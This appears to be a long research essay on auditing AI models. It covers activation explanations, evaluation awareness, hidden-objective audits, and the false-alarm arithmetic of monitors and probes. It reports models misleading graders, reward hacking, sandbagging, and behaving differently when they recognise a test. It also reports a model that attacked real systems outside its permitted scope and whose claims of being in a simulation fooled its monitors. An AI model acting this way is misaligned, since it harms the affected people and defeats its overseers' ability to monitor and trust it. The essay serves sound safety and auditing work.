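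| The model reported 491 when a tool had returned 492 | It had calculated 491 before using the tool | Attribution showed that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result |
| The model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones | It represented even numbers as earning a reward | Steering from "reward" toward "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a random direction did |

In the language case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model switched languages, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led them to suspect the training data, where they found the faulty examples. Retraining without those examples would be a stricter test of the cause, but the hypothesis had already predicted a problem in the data that nobody knew about.

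The tool case shows how a reference to deception can mislead. The researchers rigged the tool to give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model reported its result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

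The attribution result supports their explanation of where 491 came from. It provides less evidence about intent, and the lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence because NLAs sometimes miss things that a model is openly writing about. The behavior was a fault under either interpretation, because the instructions required the model to report results accurately and a user who relied on the tool would not have learned that it was broken.

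In the reward case, the researchers edited the explanation, converted both versions back into vectors with the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model switched to odd numbers, which the edit didn't mention. This suggests that the explanation had captured something the model used. But the original behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

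In a training transcript, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it had not. The code alone showed that the declaration was false. The NLA explanations added a possible motive by describing the model's actions as a trick to mislead a grader.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested. The belief is often correct, and it harms nobody. But a test is supposed to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes the test.

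Let $q$ be the share of test conversations in which the model recognizes the test, $b_1$ its rate of misbehavior when it does, and $b_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

$$q\,b_1 + (1-q)\,b_0.$$

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves in 5% of other conversations. Its measured misbehavior rate is 0.5%. If it mistakes only 2% of real conversations for tests, its rate after release is 4.9%, almost ten times as high. An internal representation of being in a test can therefore hide a safety-critical anomaly elsewhere in the model, even if its direct effects are harmless.

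Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA explanations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

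Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA measure changed when the belief should have changed. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation of any one of them referred to an evaluation. They then made three comparisons:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 coding sessions from Anthropic's own staff, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
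- They steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

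The steering result is the least independent of the three, since the steering direction and the explanations could both reflect testing as a topic rather than a belief about the current conversation. The rewritten prompts help address this problem because they kept the same tasks.

The percentages still don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. With 50 tokens per transcript, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's own writing revealed, and even tokens right next to a written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention the suspicion.

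Suppressing a representation shows whether it affects behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, recognized Anthropic's alignment tests so often that they stopped being informative. Interpretability researchers made the tests usable again by steering the model, suppressing its internal representations of being tested. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, it then misbehaved more in some tests, so part of its good behavior had depended on those representations.

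That doesn't prove that the model behaved well only because it detected a test. The direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this looks fake or suspicious", which a model also needs to recognize scams. Suppressing the test direction could therefore make the model worse at detecting harm. Comparing the result with the effect of suppressing random directions wouldn't rule this out, so researchers would also need to check whether the steered model still recognizes real scams.

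Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between models. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation with several models. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often recognized that it was being tested for alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often.

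A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behavior worse as well as better. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Here $b_1$ may be higher than $b_0$, so the test could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misbehavior as important evidence, because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

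### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers auditing a released model have no known answer to check their findings against, so they test their methods on models with deliberately planted problems. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025).

The planted objective concerned reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an answer and then use to train assistants. Reward models make mistakes that an assistant can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it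 was doing so. The model also acted on biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

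The SAEs helped, but they may have worked largely as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents. An auditor could find latents that were active during the model's odd answers and then read the training documents that activated the same latents. Later work supports this concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that Bricken and colleagues found an AI auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text.

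Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text. The agent could identify the root cause using only the NLA and conversation, without any training data. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the answer, and found references to known biases of reward models. The SAE didn't reliably improve the agent's results. It had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

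The NLA did have one indirect source of information about the documents, because its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on them. This is legitimate, since auditors of a real model could also start from copies of it. But the planted objective suits the method unusually well, because the model's training included a plain English description of it. If a model learned a bad behavior through rewards alone, the verbalizer might have no such description to draw on.

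The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the reward-model terms that would have explained them. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, so it was more useful for connecting known habits than for finding new ones.

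Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem had begun in later training and spent most of their searches on that data.

A single planted objective is a narrow basis for judging an auditing method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader one, with 56 models that have hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and don't disclose them when asked. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the hidden-objective model, so researchers outside Anthropic can repeat that audit.

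Searching a model's internals can also miss problems entirely. In another auditing game, UK AISI tested ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance on a test. Probes and SAEs were useful but fragile, and they missed some of the sandbagging models. NLAs may also miss backdoor triggers, since a model might be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other tools can detect it.

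### From misconduct to internal causes

Investigators can also start with something a model has done and work back to its causes. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that all of this was a simulation.

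Anthropic at first accepted that explanation. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this claim because the claim relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The later investigation tested those statements in several ways:

- Investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident had done so for only 1%.
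- They replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its permitted area about 45% of the time.
- They told it unambiguously that a target was on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
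- They reminded it which systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

These tests suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions. They don't show whether the model internally represented the internet as real, so the investigators also examined its activations.

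Anthropic used NLAs and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, 44 had NLA explanations that described something as real. Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

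That caution is justified because an explanation that describes a payment page as "real" may refer to how the page looks, and NLAs often get details wrong. Running the same NLA on an actual simulation would show how often it describes things as real when they aren't.

The investigators also looked for signs of rationalization in the model's answers to their questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the explanations repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and was going to continue. The word "justification", like the "deception" latent, fits both honest and dishonest arguments.

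For another model involved in the incidents, the investigators could compare answers where it continued with answers where it stopped. They asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, it rejected attacking real targets but continued anyway, and ten of those had a stable rationalization signal. They found no such signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But there were only 15 answers to that question in which the model rejected attacking real targets and did not continue. If the comparison relied on those 15, a signal with a rate of ten in 210 would be absent from all of them by chance about 48% of the time.

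The search for a cause in training was also inconclusive. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the bias didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises reduced it, which may explain why newer models do better.

The attack during the UK institute's test was a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

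Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this attack without looking at activations. They paused the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

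Behavioral experiments like these can establish that a model's answers and actions conflict, and which evidence changes them. Investigators need internal evidence to establish what the model represented when it acted, and that need is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on detecting misbehavior that models don't reveal in writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Yet when Anthropic investigated the four incidents, it trusted written reasoning and answers to questions more than any other evidence.

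NLAs can't simply replace it. They produce about 500 tokens of explanation for every activation, which makes them impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. The runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine, and may choose the ones that fit their suspicions.

An investigation can't begin until someone notices the misconduct. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Its monitors for detecting sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation were persuasive enough to mislead them too.

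## How many false alarms to expect and what they cost

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, and Anthropic reports that the review led back to the same four incidents. Even if each incident accounted for 100 flagged transcripts, only about one flag in 23,000 would have pointed to a real break-in.

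The scan flagged only 2% of the transcripts, but nearly all the flags were false alarms because real incidents were so rare. Searches for dangerous latents, neurons or activations have the same problem.

### The share of alarms that are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers. The base rate $b$ is the share of all items that are dangerous before any test. The detection rate $s$ is the share of dangerous items that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless items that it flags. Among $N$ items, $bN$ are dangerous, and the test flags $bsN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are harmless, and the test flags $(1-b)fN$ of those. The share of real alarms is therefore

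$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}.$$

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 20 are dangerous. Auditors run a test on every latent that detects 90% of the dangerous ones and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 dangerous latents and about 655 harmless ones, so only 2.7% of the alarms are real.

Dividing real alarms by false ones shows what would help most:

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

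The test affects the share of alarms that are real only through the ratio $s/f$, which is 90 here. Perfect detection would raise that share from 2.7% to 3.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 5.2%. *HALLMARK* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that check papers for invented citations. If 2% of citations were invented, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer invented citations, but 9.3% of its flags would be correct because it raised far fewer false alarms.

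In a real audit nobody knows $b$, and auditors may not be able to infer it from the number of alarms. If none of the 65,536 latents were dangerous, the test would still flag about 655, with a standard deviation of about 26. The 673 alarms in the example are within one standard deviation of that, so the auditors could not tell this model from a harmless one by counting alarms.

### Adding a second test

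Suppose the auditors run a second test, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, on the 673 flagged latents. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous latents and 33 of the 655 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real rises to 33%. But the two tests together miss about four of the 20 dangerous latents, compared with two for the first test alone.

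Independence is a strong assumption because it requires the second test to have a 5% false-alarm rate among the harmless latents that the first test flagged, and those are an unusual group. Latents for scam warnings or crime novels, for example, might set off any test that responds to text about deception. If the second test flags 60% of the harmless latents that the first one flagged, 393 false alarms remain and only 4% of the alarms are real. Auditors can estimate the actual rate by running the second test on latents that the first test flagged and that later proved harmless.

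*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested such a combination on AI agents that sometimes gave in and leaked information. The monitor stopped an agent only when both a probe and a text-based detector raised an alarm. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, and the probe alone caught 10 at the same setting, so adding the text-based detector brought no measurable gain.

The second test is often a human reviewer, who can also be unreliable. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 harmless ones, an $s/f$ of only about 1.6. If a reviewer with the same error rates checked the 673 latents, the share of real alarms would rise from 2.7% among all of them to 4.1% among those the reviewer flagged. However, the auditors were told to assume that half of the cases were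 sabotaged, and they might flag fewer harmless cases if they expected sabotage to be rare.

### When to act on an alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that an anomaly is dangerous, given everything the auditors know so far. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of acting against a harmless anomaly and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the better choice when

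$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The threshold depends on the action, because a day of extra work does much less harm than a blocked release. The table gives invented figures for the harm from a false alarm, measured in days of an investigator's work.

| Action | Cost if the anomaly is harmless | Cost of a miss | Act if $p$ exceeds |
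|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the latent for a day | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Block the release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Block the release when a miss could be catastrophic | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

After the first test, each flagged latent has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. That easily justifies spending a day examining it, but not blocking a release, unless a miss could be catastrophic. After the second test the chance is 33%, which is still below 50%, so the auditors should run causal tests such as ablation next.

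The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm. Blocking a release does, but an examination helps only if it finds the danger. If an examination takes $c$ days whether or not the latent is dangerous, and finds a real danger with probability $d$, it is worthwhile when $p\,d\,C_{\text{miss}} > c$. When it takes one day and $d$ is 80%, the threshold for $p$ is 0.125%, close to the value in the table. If it finds only 1% of real dangers, the threshold rises to 10%, and the auditors should look for a better method first.

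A release decision also applies to the whole model. If ten unresolved latents each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. Auditors who compared each latent separately with the 50% threshold would still approve the model.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Most tests require some idea of what a dangerous anomaly looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, requires only a set of trusted inputs, because it flags any input that the network processes differently from the trusted ones. Developers could remove the flagged inputs from training or investigate them.

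A common detector scores an activation vector by its Mahalanobis distance from the average of the trusted activations, which gives more weight to directions in which the trusted activations vary little. Suppose the trusted activations have two uncorrelated entries with averages of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The vector (4, 0) then has a distance of 4/2 = 2, while (0, 2) has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4. The second vector gets the higher score even though its Euclidean distance from the average is smaller.

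This can rank a harmless input as more anomalous than a harmful one. If the second entry tracks question difficulty and the trusted questions are all easy, a hard but harmless question could produce (0, 2). A harmful input that changes only the first entry, which normally varies a lot, could produce (4, 0) and look more normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models that answer correctly for "Alice" and use a faulty method for "Bob". They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing one name. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with 12 new names of each kind.

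With only the original two names, the research group EleutherAI had achieved an average AUROC of 0.95. With the new names, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
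| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best detector's figures are optimistic, because an auditor would have to choose a detector without knowing the answers. Some of Llama's low scores mean little, because it had not learned the quirk properly for hemispheres, implications or science questions. But it had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than chance on either.

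Unusual processing often has a harmless cause. EleutherAI found that hard but normal population questions produced visibly different activations in Mistral than the easy, trusted ones did, possibly because the hard questions were about smaller cities. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a normal answer of "false" differed from almost everything in the trusted set.

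A high AUROC may not mean that a detector has found bad behavior. Mistral hardly learned to behave differently for Bob in modular addition, but the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They were probably detecting some other difference, such as the names. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector worked at least as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (an AUROC of 0.83) as on those where their answers differ (0.79). An investigator who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong in the first group.

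Adding more detectors of the same kind may not help. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of another activation-based detector and at 0.99 with that of one based on SAE latents. So these detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, though not necessarily on the same inputs. Attribution-based detectors were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based ones did not improve performance.

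An AUROC of 0.82 is also less useful than it sounds when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 15% of the anomalies. With one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, 1.4% of the alarms would be real. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be effective in low-stakes applications, where developers can collect examples of bad behavior and improve the detector over time. The best detector with access to unlabeled test data averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral, but in high-stakes settings a detector has to catch the behavior the first time it appears, before any such data exist.

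### Activation monitors and realistic volumes

Activation monitors check for a specific behavior, usually with a probe, and several papers have measured how often they raise false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect errors in how models call tools. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used a detector calibrated on trusted runs to find failed agent runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, evaluated monitors on several tasks, including recognizing high-stakes requests. The last column below applies each pair of rates to a case where one item in 1,000 is bad.

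| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that leak information (*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*) | 82% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 64% | 5% (intended) | 1.3% |
| Failed agent runs (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*) | about 63% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Tool errors in 70-billion-parameter models (*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*) | 90% | about 34% | 0.3% |
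| Tool errors in models with about 8 billion parameters (same paper) | 90% | 50–60% | 0.2% |

The detection rate for failed runs can be calculated from the paper's other figures. The paper reports that 25% of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. On the leak probe's own test data, 24% of its flags were correct, much higher than in the last column, because leaks were more common in that data.

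Gao also shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the false-alarm rate its operators can accept. The monitor read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had just received malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds. For example, if 8% of harmless cases score above every dangerous case and the other 92% score below every dangerous case, the AUROC is 0.92, but the monitor detects no dangerous cases at any threshold that gives fewer than 8% false alarms.

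Thresholds also may not carry over to new data. In the same experiment, two other monitors with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors always fail. On high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with text features caught 64% of cases at the 5% false-alarm setting and 74% at the 10% setting.

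False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^n.$$

If each check has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20. If false alarms cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks are affected. Operators should therefore measure the false alarm rate per task if one alarm is enough to stop the task.

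Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes a lot of harmless data. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. For a rate of 1%, the same formula gives 299 cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao could not certify any threshold.

Those requirements become severe for a popular assistant. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises nine real alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about eight in a million, and showing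 that would require testing the monitor on roughly 370,000 harmless conversations.

### Probes for reward hacking

The arithmetic is very different for a common behavior such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut without doing what its developers wanted. For example, it might copy an answer key or manipulate the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorized solutions, so these percentages cover much more than serious attacks.

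Goodfire's researchers found a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. They wrote simple code examples and took the difference between average activations with and without the behavior. To check what the direction represented, they looked for internet texts that strongly activated it. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. These results are encouraging because neither text is about a coding agent gaming its tests, but they also show that the direction can be active when a model is only processing text about cheating.

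The researchers then built probes that caught some cases that language models had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. When half of all attempts involve reward hacking, even a mediocre monitor that detects 80% of cases and has a 10% false-alarm rate would be right in 89% of its alarms. If only one attempt in 1,000 involved reward hacking, just 0.8% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A high share of correct alarms on today's benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a probe would work for rare sabotage, or even for reward hacking once developers had mostly eliminated it.

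Even when most alarms are real, there can be too many to review individually. Goodfire suggests pausing runs automatically and using the alarms to find faulty training tasks that encourage cheating. One faulty task may cause thousands of alarms, so developers can fix the task without reviewing every alarm.

Monitors can also estimate how common a behavior is, even if they are often wrong about individual cases. If a monitor flags a share $r$ of all attempts, then $r = bs + (1-b)f$, and the base rate is

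$$b = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s$ at 80%, $f$ at 5% and half of all attempts flagged, the base rate is 60%. The estimate is unreliable for rare behavior. If the monitor flags 5.1% of attempts, the formula gives 0.13%, but the true rate would be zero if $f$ were actually 5.1%. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, similarly conclude that language models that read transcripts are useful for measuring how often misbehavior occurs, but not for catching nearly every case. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging.

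Probes also need to be compared with simpler checks. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model that learned to exploit a planted bug in the grader of an arithmetic task. Probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment can't show whether probes would help with subtle ones.

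### What false alarms cost

False alarms most directly take up investigators' time. Hall and Thompson describe how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze them. That incident was real and unusually large, so a typical false alarm would take far less time and money. But investigators don't know in advance that an alarm is false, and a convincing one could lead to weeks of work.

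False alarms also interrupt useful work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it is wrong, the developers lose the rest of the task, which can mean many hours of computing for a long agent run. A single unresolved alarm before a release could also delay the model.

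Removing a suspicious component because of a false alarm can do more damage than the delay. LLaMA2-7B, for example, lost nearly half its accuracy when researchers set four harmless activations to zero. The damage can also affect safety. In Basu and colleagues' triage experiment, suppressing hazard concepts made the model lose more correct detections than it gained. When an alarm is weak, examining the component further is therefore much safer than deleting it.

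People may also stop responding to alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the about 12,700 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these in the previous two hours.

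The study did not assign alarms at random, so the nurses may have been slower partly because they were busier. A delay of minutes also rarely matters in an AI audit. The greater risk is probably that auditors dismiss alarms after a quick look because the last hundred were false.

### How many false alarms an audit should tolerate

The main argument for tolerating false alarms is that misses can do far more harm. A false alarm might waste a day, while a miss could lead to the release of a model that sabotages its users' code. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, auditors should be willing to examine almost 1,000 harmless latents to find one dangerous one. Later tests can also correct a false alarm but not a miss, which is why Jiralerspong and Bricken accepted more false positives from their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

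This argument is convincing for early tests if someone or something can examine all the alarms. Anthropic could tolerate 9.2 million flags because Claude did the second review. But suppose the auditors in the first example have time to examine only 50 latents. If they pick 50 at random from the 673 that the first test flagged, they can expect to examine one or two dangerous ones. If they instead run the independent second test on all 673, about 49 remain, including 16 dangerous ones, and they can examine them all. The second test wrongly clears two dangerous latents, but the auditors examine far more dangerous ones than they would by picking at random.

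Alarm fatigue weakens the case for a looser first test when people have to review the alarms. Suppose the auditors loosen the test, raising its detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The number of alarms rises from 673 to about 3,300. If this makes the auditors careless and they recognize only 60% of the real dangers they review, down from 90%, the whole audit finds 57% of the dangerous latents, compared with 81% under the stricter test.

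Gao describes two ways to choose a threshold. Operators can weigh the benefit of each detection against the burden of each false alarm, which makes sense when a computer handles the alarms and each one adds about the same burden. Or they can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many dangerous cases as possible within it. A limit is better for human reviewers, because the burden of one more alarm rises sharply once they can no longer give each alarm proper attention.

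## How engineers decide which flaws can stay in service

Reviewers who confirm that an anomaly is real still have to decide whether the model can go into use with it. Engineers make the same decision about flaws in metal by carrying out fitness-for-service assessments, in which they work out whether a flaw could grow enough to cause a failure before the next inspection. Rejecting every visible flaw would condemn many sound structures, because large steel and aluminum structures usually contain some flaws and more sensitive instruments find more of them. It would also offer no protection against flaws that inspectors miss.

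### Planning for flaws that inspectors miss

The US Air Force adopted this approach after a crash, as Lincoln (2000) recounts in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*. Since 1958 it had calculated a "safe life" for each type of aircraft by putting one through a fatigue test and dividing the hours it survived by a safety factor, usually four. The wing structure of the F-111 fighter-bomber lasted 16,000 simulated hours. Because the test loads were harsher than normal use, the Air Force approved the aircraft for 6,000 hours. The crash came in December 1969, when an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 hours.

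The wing had been cracked since it was made. Magnetic, ultrasonic and X-ray inspections had all missed the crack, partly because of its orientation. The fatigue test had measured how long a sound wing would last, so it was little help in predicting how long a cracked one would.

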